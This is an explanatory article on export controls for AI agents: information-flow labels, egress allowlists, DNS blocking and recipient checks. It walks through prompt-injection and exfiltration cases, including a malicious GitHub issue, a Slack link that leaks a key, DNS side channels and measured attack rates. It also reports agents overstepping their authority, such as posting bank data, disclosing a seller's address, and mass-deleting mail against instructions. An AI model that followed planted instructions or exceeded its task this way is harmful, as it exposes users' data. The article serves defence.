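# Approval gates and volume limits for AI agents that export data

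## How a reporting agent sends data out and what goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are small programs that let it query a database, open a mailbox or send a message. The model writes a request, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text. This cycle repeats until the job ends. Many useful jobs end with the agent sending data to someone. An agent exports data when it moves the data to a reader or system outside the place that held it. A leak is an export that nobody authorised, whether an attacker, a mistake or an overreaching agent causes it. Approval gates, which hold an export until a person allows it, and volume limits, which cap how much data may leave, are two ways a company can let the right exports through and stop the rest.

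Blocking everything is rarely an option, because some agents have to send data to do their jobs. Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, now called SpaceXSI, sells an agent product called Grok Bot. *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its own staff use a sales bot to write call notes into the customer database and draft follow-ups, and an operations bot to process invoices that arrive in Gmail. By November 2026, five more bots worked in the company's accounting department. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes them as covering everything from setting up a customer's account to collecting payment, and as involving a person when the work needs judgment or approval. These bots could not bill customers if they were blocked from sending anything. The description comes from the product's vendor, so it is better evidence that such agents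 exist than that they run safely.

### The path of one report

The example throughout is a simpler agent that can read a company's customer database and the sales team's inbox. Every week it emails a sales summary to five managers and one outside auditor.

On Monday morning a scheduler starts the agent with a standing task that a staff member wrote once. The agent queries the database for the week's orders, then searches the inbox, because some of what the managers want to know, such as a cancelled order or a disputed bill, turns up there first. Both sets of results enter the model's context, the text it uses to generate its next words. The model writes the summary and calls the send tool, filling in the recipients, subject, body and attachments.

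No data has left yet. The program behind the send tool then builds an email from those fields and passes it to a mail relay, a server that accepts outgoing mail from the company's systems and forwards each copy towards its recipient. The managers' copies go to the company's mail server. The auditor's copy goes over the internet to an accounting firm, and the company cannot take it back once the auditor has opened it.

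Egress is network traffic that leaves a controlled environment, and it only partly overlaps with export. The auditor's copy is both. The managers' copies are exports because they carry customer data out of the database to new readers, but they may never leave the company's network, and a firewall at its edge would not detect them. Exposure inside the network still matters. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that an engineer at Meta followed an agent's faulty guidance and so exposed sensitive company and user data to other employees for about two hours. The engineer moved the data and the agent only advised, but a company that monitored only egress would miss this kind of exposure.

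### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in content an agent reads, and that the agent then follows as an instruction. It works because the task, the database rows and the emails all reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions from the company. Someone could therefore get the customer list without a password by sending the sales inbox an email that looks like an order query but includes a line saying that the auditor has changed firms and now needs the full customer table at a new address.

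Krebs on Security (2026) describes a real attack that began this way, although it delivered software rather than stealing records. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used a model to automatically handle the issues (bug reports and requests) that anyone could post to its project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 28 January an attacker posted an issue whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular repository. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, and thousands of machines ended up running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, without their owners' consent. The security firm grith.ai compared this to a "confused deputy", a program that has real authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

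In June 2025, Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, named the general danger the "lethal trifecta". As Krebs on Security recounts it, the trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the private data and sending it out. The reporting agent has all three by design. It needs the database for the data it summarises, the inbox for updates such as the cancelled order, and the send tool to deliver the summary.

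Removing the inbox would still leave untrusted content. Roi Nisimi and Saurav Hiremath of Orca Security, whom Krebs on Security also quotes, warn about injections in "overlooked fields" that agents fetch, and a customer database has many such fields. If customers type their own company names and delivery notes into a web form, outsiders have written part of the private data.

Willison (2026) argues that the only solution is to cut one of the three legs, and that the sending leg is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. Willison was responding to Lockdown Mode, an OpenAI setting that limits ChatGPT's outbound network requests. The argument is persuasive for a chat assistant, because most of its answers go back to the person who asked. But a reporting agent's job is to send data, so the remaining option is to restrict sending until the agent can send the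 weekly summary to six people and very little else.

The trifecta also describes how data is stolen, so it is little help in understanding leaks in which nobody steals the data, including several that the press reported in the autumn of 2026.

### Three causes of a leak

The reporting agent can leak data by sending it to the wrong recipient, following planted instructions, or exceeding its task. These causes are worth separating because a check that catches one can miss another.

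A reporting agent can send private data to the wrong people. Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, had connected a Grok Bot to his bank account. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac as writing that the agent posted his personal bank balances, under his own name, in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service. The post, a "monthly financial audit", appeared in the executives' channel and itemised his spending on a home gym in a barn, down to the septic tank drains and the payments on his cards. When Mac complained, the bot accepted the blame and offered to delete the post if it was still up, but deleting it would not undo the disclosure to colleagues who had already read it.

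No attacker was involved, but accounts of the cause differ. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. Both could be right, since a shared machine would explain how an agent with the bank data could also reach the company's Slack, and confusing names would explain why it picked that channel. SpaceXAI's announcement described staff running several bots in parallel, with one managing the others, so it would not be unusual for one person to have several agents working side by side.

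Either way, many plausible safeguards would have let the post through. The agent had access to Slack, the account was Mac's, and executive channels ordinarily contain documents like financial audits. The only error was sending that document to those readers. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a similar problem at Meta, citing internal company posts according to which its consumer agent, Muse, sent users chats seemingly meant for other people. The reporting agent could make this kind of mistake just by picking the mailing list for all sales staff instead of the one for sales managers.

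**Planted instructions.** In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal secrets through Slack's built-in AI assistant (Willison, 2024). The attacker plants instructions where the assistant will read them. When a user later asks the assistant for, say, an API key (a password that one program uses to call another), it replies with what looks like an error message and a link to log in again. The link's web address contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker's server. PromptArmor said the instructions could also be hidden in white text in a PDF that a user uploads to Slack. Slack's owner, Salesforce, responded that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data (TechRadar, *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more*).

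The assistant answered the right person and never contacted the attacker. The data reached the attacker when that person clicked the link. A planted email could lead the reporting agent to put the same kind of link into the weekly summary. The summary would still go to the correct five managers and the correct auditor, so a check of the recipient list would find nothing wrong.

**Exceeding the task.** An agent may have a legitimate reason to hold data but send it at a time or in an amount that nobody agreed to. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house without telling*, reports that Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* adds that the seller, tech reviewer Matt Robb, had let Muse manage conversations with buyers and had given it his address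 as the pickup location. Muse accepted a lower price, sent the address and told the buyer, who was by then outside the building, that Robb was there, although he was out. The buyer was genuine and would have needed the address eventually, so neither the recipient nor the data was wrong in itself. Robb says he never agreed to let Muse decide when to disclose it.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. Similarly, a reporting agent whose query for the weekly totals failed could email the whole customer table instead, and it might well send it to the correct six people.

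### Checks outside the agent

One response is to tell the agent to be more careful. Robb says he told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested the instruction with friends, the address went out again. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it mass-delete messages from her inbox. Krebs on Security quotes her saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. These anecdotes suggest that an instruction in a prompt is a weak safeguard, because it is only one piece of text in the context, alongside anything an attacker has planted there. Two cases are not enough to estimate how often such instructions fail.

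Export controls therefore have to work whatever the agent proposes, even if it asks to mail the entire database to a stranger, for any of the reasons above or for none that anyone can reconstruct. So the checks run outside the agent, in a program that it cannot alter. This program is called an export gateway if it checks every export and is the only one with the credentials to send. In the example, the agent gives up its mail password, and its send tool instead submits a request to the gateway, which decides whether to pass the message to the relay. If the agent kept a password or could open its own web connection, it could bypass the gateway.

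Willison favors checks that are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict, and that do not rely on an AI system's judgment, because a sufficiently devious text can subvert an AI judge too. A second model that reads outgoing mail may still catch things that fixed rules miss, but it should not be the only safeguard between the customer table and the internet.

The same caution applies to whatever a human reviewer sees. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, warned in a post quoted by Krebs on Security that an attacker who controls an agent can filter and modify the messages its owner reads. A manager who approves the weekly summary based only on the agent's description of it has not checked what the summary contains.

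A gateway that takes nothing on the agent's word has to settle four things about each message:

- **What** is in it? It could be a table of weekly totals, or rows with customers' names and balances, or a link with a balance in its web address. Part of the answer lies in reader sets, labels on the data that list who may receive it.
- **To whom** is it going? The gateway needs the actual person or system at the far end, whatever display name the agent filled in. Mac's bank report failed here.
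- **How much** is leaving? A limit on the single email is not enough, because a customer table can also go out in fifty small pieces over a month.
- **Who agreed** to it? The member of staff who set up the schedule agreed to a summary for six readers. That agreement does not stretch to an attachment, or to a seventh reader, that the agent adds later.

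## What makes an export authorised

An export is authorised when someone entitled to decide has agreed to its particular combination of data, recipient, purpose and channel. For example, whoever scheduled the weekly report agreed that the week's sales figures may go by company email to six named people, five to run the sales team and one to audit the accounts. Approving the auditor as a recipient of this report does not authorise everything an agent might send to the auditor.

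Permission to read data does not include permission to pass it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what agents disclose to outside tools, gives the example of a postal address. An agent may need to share the address to arrange a delivery, but has no reason to include it in a product-support request. The two messages could go to the same shop and differ only in purpose.

### Sensitive data and trusted recipients

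Neither a list of sensitive data that must never leave nor a list of trusted partners who may receive anything can reliably determine which exports are authorised, though either would be a simpler rule. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to explain why. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in keeping with the norms of its setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty.

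Even data as sensitive as a salary can be shared without violating privacy. Nissenbaum points out that tax authorities require people to report their earnings and building owners expect tenants to explain their finances. Passing the same figure to a curious colleague probably would violate privacy. A gateway that blocked every salary would stop payroll as well as leaks. Data that looks harmless can also cause trouble. For example, the retailer Target used ordinary purchase records to identify pregnant customers.

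Trusting the recipient is not enough to make an export authorised either. Nissenbaum imagines the US Census Bureau handing its raw data to the immigration service. Both are government bodies that hold a great deal of personal data, but the transfer would still break the terms on which people filled in the census. Similarly, a company can trust its auditor with the ledger but have no reason to send over its customers' delivery notes.

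Purpose is not among the five parameters. Anupam Datta, who worked on formalising the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, and Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded", because one company can obtain another's data by taking it over. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes earlier "Hippocratic" databases, which attached a purpose and a record of consent to the data and enforced both whenever a program read it. Agents need something similar, because they can pick up data for one job and use it in another. Muse, for instance, had Matt Robb's address for arranging pickups, and sent it out for a pickup he had not agreed to.

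The channel is part of the transmission principle. In PromptArmor's attack, Slack's assistant answered the right person, but a link in the answer sent a secret key elsewhere.

Contextual integrity has weaknesses as a guide for software. People disagree about norms, and many norms are unwritten, so a gateway cannot apply them. The theory also favours settled practice by default, and Nissenbaum concedes that critics may see settled practice as whatever suits the powerful. The theory identifies the fields an export rule needs, but someone at the company has to fill them in.

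### What the send request leaves out

Even if the company has filled them in and the rule for the auditor is "totals only", the gateway can still make the wrong decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only summary totals. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary.

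Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a checker can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation is evident from the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out. The agent could also break the totals-only rule without an attacker, by attaching the wrong file, and the request would again show no sign of a violation.

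To catch cumulative violations, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every tool call and each file's lineage, meaning the sources it came from. In a test on 120 scripted violations, it detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. Without lineage, it detected only 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier steps, it detected 16. The 120 cases are variants of 24 templates, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real company, but the drop is large enough to show that tracking lineage substantially improved detection.

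In another test, they removed the comparison with the user's own restriction, so the monitor could only flag actions that looked sensitive in general. It detected 30 of the 80 and raised three times as many false alerts. A file's origin is of limited use in deciding whether an export is authorised unless the gateway also has a record of what the user agreed to.

### Reader sets and lineage

One way to use lineage is to attach a reader set to every source. When an agent combines sources, the program intersects their reader sets, so the result may go only to people who appear in all of them.

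Take three of the report's six readers: Priya and Tom, who are sales managers, and Ruth, the outside auditor.

1. The company labels its sources. The weekly order totals may go to {Priya, Tom, Ruth}. The sales inbox may go to {Priya, Tom}, because customers write there in confidence.
2. The agent queries the order totals. Its context now has the label {Priya, Tom, Ruth}.
3. The agent searches the inbox for cancelled orders. The program intersects the two sets: {Priya, Tom, Ruth} ∩ {Priya, Tom} = {Priya, Tom}.
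4. The model writes the summary, which inherits the label {Priya, Tom}.
5. The agent asks to email the summary to all three. Ruth is not in the set, so the gateway refuses.

If the agent had also opened a bonus forecast with the label {Tom, Ruth}, only Tom would remain as a permitted recipient. If the sources in a context have no reader in common, nobody may receive anything written from it. In general, if a message draws on sources with reader sets L₁ to Lₖ, the gateway allows a set of recipients R only if every member of R belongs to L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₖ.

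In step 4, the summary inherits the inbox's restriction even if it never mentions an email. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did.

Security labels of this kind are much older than language models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1976. For agents, the usual starting points are two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which Microsoft researchers designed to label every message and tool result and to check the labels before each tool call. The check is ordinary code and does not depend on the model's judgment. FIDES also marks data as trusted or untrusted, so a policy can prevent text in a stranger's email from triggering an important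 action. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks.

Both systems try to avoid the problem in step 4, where one restricted email limits everything the agent writes afterwards. They put the email's text into a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model cannot read. The model can still write "send the contents of this variable to Priya", and the surrounding program fills in the text. If the email must be summarised first, a separate model with no tools writes the summary, which goes into another variable. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL agent cannot change its plan in response to what tools return, while a FIDES agent may open a variable but is then subject to the restrictions on its contents.

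This suggests sending the weekly report as two emails. The managers' version can include the cancelled orders from the inbox. Ruth's version uses only the order totals, and its label still includes her.

Even when the labels are right, reader sets limit the damage from an injection but do not stop it from influencing the agent. The customer table cannot go to a stranger, but a planted email could still make the agent send Priya a misleading report. Costa and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers the data an agent sends, not what an observer infers from its actions. If Ruth received a second email only in weeks with a disputed bill, she could infer the dispute from its arrival.

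Kolluri and colleagues allow a send if every recipient is in the reader set, or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send. Costa and colleagues justify the second condition by arguing that, without untrusted influence, a send to someone outside the reader set can be taken as intentional. Shane Mac's bank report gives good reason to doubt this, because it reached his colleagues without any attacker's help. A company that worries about mistakes as well as attacks should apply the reader check to every export.

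### Tools that read and send in one call

The timing of the check also matters. Some tools read and send data in a single call, so the data is not yet in the agent's context when the request arrives. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of share_legal_packet, a test tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company.

Suppose the context has the label {Priya, Tom, Ruth}, the ledger may go only to {Priya, Tom}, and the agent asks the tool to send the packet to Ruth. A gateway that checks the current label finds Ruth there and approves the request. The tool then reads the ledger and sends it. The label shrinks to {Priya, Tom} only after Ruth has the file.

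APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) avoids this by working out the label the call would produce. Every tool comes with a declaration of the data it will read, including that data's reader set. Before the tool runs, APPA intersects the declared set with the current one, gets {Priya, Tom}, and refuses the call without opening the ledger. The example shows that checking only the current label is unsafe for a tool of this kind.

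The method depends on accurate declarations. APPA checks what the tool returned before passing it to the model, but by then a wrongly declared tool may already have sent an email. If a tool has no declaration, APPA treats its output as unknown and refuses to send it anywhere sensitive until an approved procedure has given it a label. Where a company controls the tool, it would be simpler to split it into one tool that reads and another that sends.

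### Scanning the text instead

Labelling every source is a lot of work, and many companies already have data loss prevention products that seem to make it unnecessary. These products scan outgoing messages for known patterns, such as payment card numbers, listed keywords or passages from registered documents. They don't need lineage, so they can catch a card number in a database field that nobody labelled.

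But a language model rewrites much of what it handles. The sentence "The Leeds bakery that cancelled on Tuesday still owes us about forty thousand" contains no account number and may match no row in the customer table, but it would be useful to a competitor. Kravchenko and colleagues list such paraphrasing as a general weakness of content filters. A reader set would block the sentence however the model worded it, because the agent got the information from the inbox.

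Another option is to have the agent judge what it may disclose. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 105 simulated scenarios, running each three times per attack. In one, an agent working for Jane Thompson holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily tries to extract it. One of the better defences was a prompt from an earlier project called SPR. It told the agent to respond to any request for information by checking the sender, asking Mark for consent and waiting for his answer. With this prompt, only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items leaked under SPR's own attacks.

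Shim and colleagues then tried requests that did not look like requests for information. They also built their own defence, FlowSeal, which uses code outside the agent to intercept every write or share. The table gives the proportion of sensitive items that leaked under each.

| What Emily does | SPR's prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
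| Asks the agent to clean up a list of true and false entries about Mark | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's running text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the one-word reply, which makes little difference to the comparison. In the clean-up, the cleverest of the attacks, the agent deletes the false entries and leaves the true ones, so Emily learns which are true even though the agent has written nothing about Mark. A content scanner would have no outgoing text to scan. FlowSeal can catch this attack because it treats changing a page that Emily can read as sending her something, and the agent had read Mark's records before making the change.

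FlowSeal still relies on a model, but only when the agent has read protected records and the recipient has no authorisation. A separate model then compares the proposed text with the records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that let everything through, leakage on the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. When they blocked everything, the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. Much of the result therefore depends on an AI judge, which is a concern given Willison's warning about such judges. This one is better protected than most because it never reads Emily's side of the conversation and the agent cannot skip it.

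The study has other weak points. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and models of a similar age, so newer ones might leak less under a prompt alone. FlowSeal also blocked exports that it should have allowed. In a variant where the person concerned would consent if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the records, against 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, mainly because its agents asked for consent less often. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, which they describe as leaving enforcement to the model, although Costa and colleagues describe its policy checks as running in code. The results are good evidence for putting the check outside the agent, but they don't show that FlowSeal beats FIDES.

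### Averages that reveal a salary

Summaries are harder than the exports above because they are supposed to be safe to share. Suppose the agent reports a team's average salary to the auditor each month. In March the team has five people and the average is 70,000. In April a sixth person joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the average is 72,000. Total pay has risen from 5 × 70,000 = 350,000 to 6 × 72,000 = 432,000, so the two averages and the team sizes reveal that the new colleague earns 82,000.

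Neither email contains anyone's salary, so a scanner would pass both, and a careful person who saw only one would pass it. The two exports, made a month apart, are a violation only when taken together.

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) explains the basic rule with an industry that has only two companies. If an office publishes their combined turnover of £1,000,000, company A can subtract its own £400,000 and learn that its rival's turnover is £600,000. With a third company and a total of £1,200,000, A learns only that the other two share £800,000. A published figure should therefore cover at least three people or companies. Many secure research facilities set a higher minimum, because people can combine one figure with others.

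A minimum count is not enough if one member of the group is much larger than the rest. If a supermarket chain accounts for 95% of a region's sales, the regional total is a good estimate of the chain's sales, however many corner shops the region has. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* lists two further rules that Ireland's statistics office uses to address this. The office withholds a total if the few largest contributors make up too much of it (a dominance rule) or if someone could use it to estimate one contributor's figure too closely (the p% rule).

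Withholding one figure may not be enough either. If a table leaves out the northern region but prints the other regions and the national total, anyone can recover the missing number by subtraction. *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistics office CBS, calls the remedy secondary suppression. The office also removes some figures that would be safe on their own, and tries to remove as few as possible.

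None of these rules fully solves the salary problem. Groups of five and six both pass a minimum group size of three. A minimum of ten would block both, but the same subtraction works when a team grows from ten to eleven. For any n, if the average salary goes from A to B as a team grows from n people to n + 1, the newcomer earns (n + 1)B − nA.

Rounding helps more as the group grows. If the agent rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, the two sums can be off by up to 2,500 and 3,000, so the sixth salary lies between 76,500 and 87,500, which is still rather revealing. For a team that grows from 100 people to 101, the same rounding makes the subtraction useless, because the result can be off by about 100,000 in either direction. For small teams, the gateway has to record what it releases and compare each new average with that record. Lineage makes this possible because it can show that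 two averages cover the same people except for one.

### Who may release a summary

Reader sets alone would prevent this leak, but only by blocking the averages altogether. An average inherits the reader set of the payroll, which does not include Ruth. The invoice totals inherit the reader set of the invoice rows, which doesn't include her either, even though the company wants her to have the totals. Reading more data cannot fix this, because intersecting reader sets never adds readers. Someone must be able to add them, which security researchers call declassification.

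Nissenbaum similarly argues that the norms for shopping records do not automatically apply to data derived from them. A pregnancy inferred from the records may need stricter norms, while a total over thousands of orders may need looser ones, so someone has to make a new decision about the derived data.

In the British research facilities that Griffiths and colleagues describe, analysts work with confidential data inside a secure system, and results leave only after a trained output checker has reviewed them. Facilities differ in how much discretion the checker has. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, distinguishes facilities where the minimum group size is a hard limit from those where it is a default that the analyst and checker can discuss. A gateway can enforce a hard limit by itself, but a person has to be involved if the limit is open to discussion.

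Even experts disagree about particular cases. Britain's Department of Health refused to publish some abortion statistics because the counts were so small that people might identify the women. The High Court ruled that it should publish them, on the grounds that the statistics were anonymous.

An agent should not decide whether its own output may be released, since whatever misled it about the data could also mislead it about the release. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask a person to declassify data, but dropped the idea. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so they prefer to have a person approve individual calls. Kravchenko and colleagues also let a person approve individual calls, but they add a second route that doesn't need a person each time. In this route, the company registers a fixed procedure in advance, such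 as one that removes personal details, and specifies which label its output will have.

Costa and colleagues suggest that, as a shortcut, a policy could release answers that can carry very little information, such as a yes or no. This is reasonable for a yes or no but risky for numbers, because a single number can reveal someone's salary. Kravchenko and colleagues are stricter and do not treat a restricted format as a reason to widen the set of permitted readers.

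The weekly report could use a registered procedure. The finance director, who is responsible for the order data, approves a fixed query that totals the week's orders by region and leaves out any region with fewer than ten customers. If someone could work out the missing total by subtraction, the query withholds a second region too. It gives the result a reader set of all six recipients. The agent can run the query but cannot change it, and never handles the rows behind the totals. If the agent then adds a line from the inbox to the auditor's copy, the reader set shrinks back to the five managers and the gateway blocks that copy.

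## Restricting where data can go

Labels and lineage protect only the exports that pass through the gateway, and an agent that can open its own web connection can bypass it. A company has to block the other routes out, then decide which recipients the gateway may send data to.

### Closing every route but one

Under default-deny egress, nothing leaves the agent's environment unless a rule permits it, whereas many networks allow outgoing traffic by default. The hosts, addresses or recipients that the rules permit make up a destination allowlist.

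The company first blocks the agent from connecting directly to outside servers. It runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings. A firewall drops all traffic from the sandbox except traffic to a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The firewall is necessary because code that the agent writes can ignore a setting that tells it to use the proxy. If it does, the firewall stops it from connecting.

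The proxy compares each request with the allowlist. The reporting agent needs only four entries: the customer database, the sales inbox, the export gateway and the service that runs its language model. It doesn't need the mail relay, because only the gateway sends mail, and it doesn't need the open web.

Name lookups need the same control. Before a program connects to a host by name, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for the host's numerical address. A program can leak data by putting it in the name it looks up, because the query may reach a server that the name's owner controls. The sandbox should therefore have no access to public DNS, and the proxy should do lookups only for names on the allowlist.

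At least two large vendors left this route open. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path to the public internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could have leaked a user's messages and uploaded files through it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the path used DNS requests, and OpenAI closed it on 20 February with no evidence that anyone had misused it.

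Amazon Web Services (AWS) had advertised a sandbox for agents' code as offering "complete isolation with no external access", but the security firm BeyondTrust (2026) found that public DNS queries still got out. BeyondTrust added in April that AWS had fixed this. A test published on haitmg.pl that month found the same leak in a different AWS mode, which puts the agent on the customer's private network, unless the customer added a DNS firewall. The two results are compatible because they concern different modes, though the tester also writes a cloud auditing tool and so has some interest in such findings.

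Rules can restrict the method and path of a web request as well as its host. The method is the type of request, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data, and the path is the part of the address after the host name. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a settings screen for its coding assistant, Codex, where developers choose which domains and methods the agent may use. A rule that allows only GET can still let data out, because a GET request can carry data in its address, as the link in PromptArmor's Slack attack did. It is safer to allow specific paths and refuse anything appended to them. The proxy can check methods and paths only if it decrypts the traffic, so the sandbox has to accept the proxy's certificate.

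An agent restricted to a list of complete, fixed addresses can still leak a small amount of data through its choice of address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* makes this point about OpenAI's protections and notes that an attacker could use thousands of addresses. Choosing one of N addresses conveys up to log₂ N bits. With 1,024 addresses that is 10 bits, enough to reveal a salary below one million to the nearest thousand. The attacker must see which address the agent chose, so this leak matters more for an agent that browses the web than for one limited to four known hosts.

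### How much a network rule helps

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often a web page could make an agent leak a secret. In 480 runs, they asked an agent to summarise a page containing an instruction to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. They varied where the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

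The agent sent data in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It sent data in 238 of the 240 runs where the instruction asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of the 240 where the instruction asked for pieces. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw looked harmless, so checking the agent's answers would have missed them. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the outside server.

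Lan and colleagues then tried several defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags that mark web text as untrusted | 100% |
| A system prompt that forbids following web text | 67% |
| Tags and system prompt together | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the agent still tried to send the secret every time. The allowlist blocked every attempt, as expected, because the attacker's domain was not on it. The prompt defences failed more than half the time, which is a more informative result.

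The 88% is a poor guide to current agents. The experiment used a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, with the secret in plain view and almost no system prompt. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the attacker. They also report that when the secret was sent in pieces, sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of runs but in the first three requests in only 16%. This looks wrong, because by their definition the second figure cannot be lower than the first.

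Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives much lower attack success rates for a newer model. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

But the same article describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. A network rule applies no matter who gave the instruction, so it would have blocked the request if the outside address was not on the allowlist.

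### Fixing the recipients

Network rules can't restrict email by recipient. One mail server can deliver to almost any address, so a rule that permits the server permits every recipient it can reach. At the network level, a message to Ruth, the auditor, looks much like a message to a stranger. The gateway should therefore check recipients, since it can read the address fields before it passes the message to the mail relay.

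Nylas, a company that sells a programming interface for email, publishes sample code for such a check. A small program called a wrapper does the gateway's job. It checks every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields, and refuses the whole message if any of them fails. There are four main ways to decide which addresses pass:

| Rule | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant list of exact addresses | A scheduled report to the same readers | Someone has to update it when a reader leaves |
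| Directory group, such as "sales managers" | Internal reports whose readers change with staffing | Anyone who can edit the group can add a reader |
| Addresses from the original thread | Replies to customers and suppliers | The person who started the thread may be the attacker |
| Domain rule | Notices that anyone at an organisation may read | It admits everyone with an address there |

A fixed list works for the weekly report because it goes to the same six people. The list should contain individuals' addresses where possible. If an entry is a mailing list, the gateway needs to look up its members, because one approved address could otherwise deliver the report to the entire sales staff.

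A directory group saves work when managers join or leave. The gateway looks up the members each time it sends, so a manager who changes jobs stops receiving the report once the directory is up to date. The agent must not be able to edit the directory. Ruth works for another firm and probably isn't in the directory, so the company might use a group for the managers and a fixed address for her.

For replies, Nylas recommends that the wrapper take the recipients from the original message's "from" and "reply-to" fields and let the agent write only the body. An instruction in the email to copy a new address then has no effect. However, the sender fills in both fields, so if a stranger emails the sales inbox asking for the customer table, this rule allows a reply to the stranger. The gateway still needs a reader set to decide whether that person may have the data.

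The weekly report doesn't need a domain rule, because an exact list of addresses is hardly more trouble for six readers. Nylas treats a domain rule as the right default, and such a rule does catch an address that the model invented at an unknown domain. But a rule for Ruth's firm would let the agent write to anyone who works there, and a rule for gmail.com would let it write to anyone with a free Gmail account.

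Nylas recognises that a message can go to the wrong person at the right domain. It recommends at least 14 days of dry runs, in which the agent writes its messages but the wrapper, instead of sending them, reports the recipients for a person to check. The sample code reports only the "to" field, though, so a wrong colleague in the "cc" field would pass the domain check and not appear in the report.

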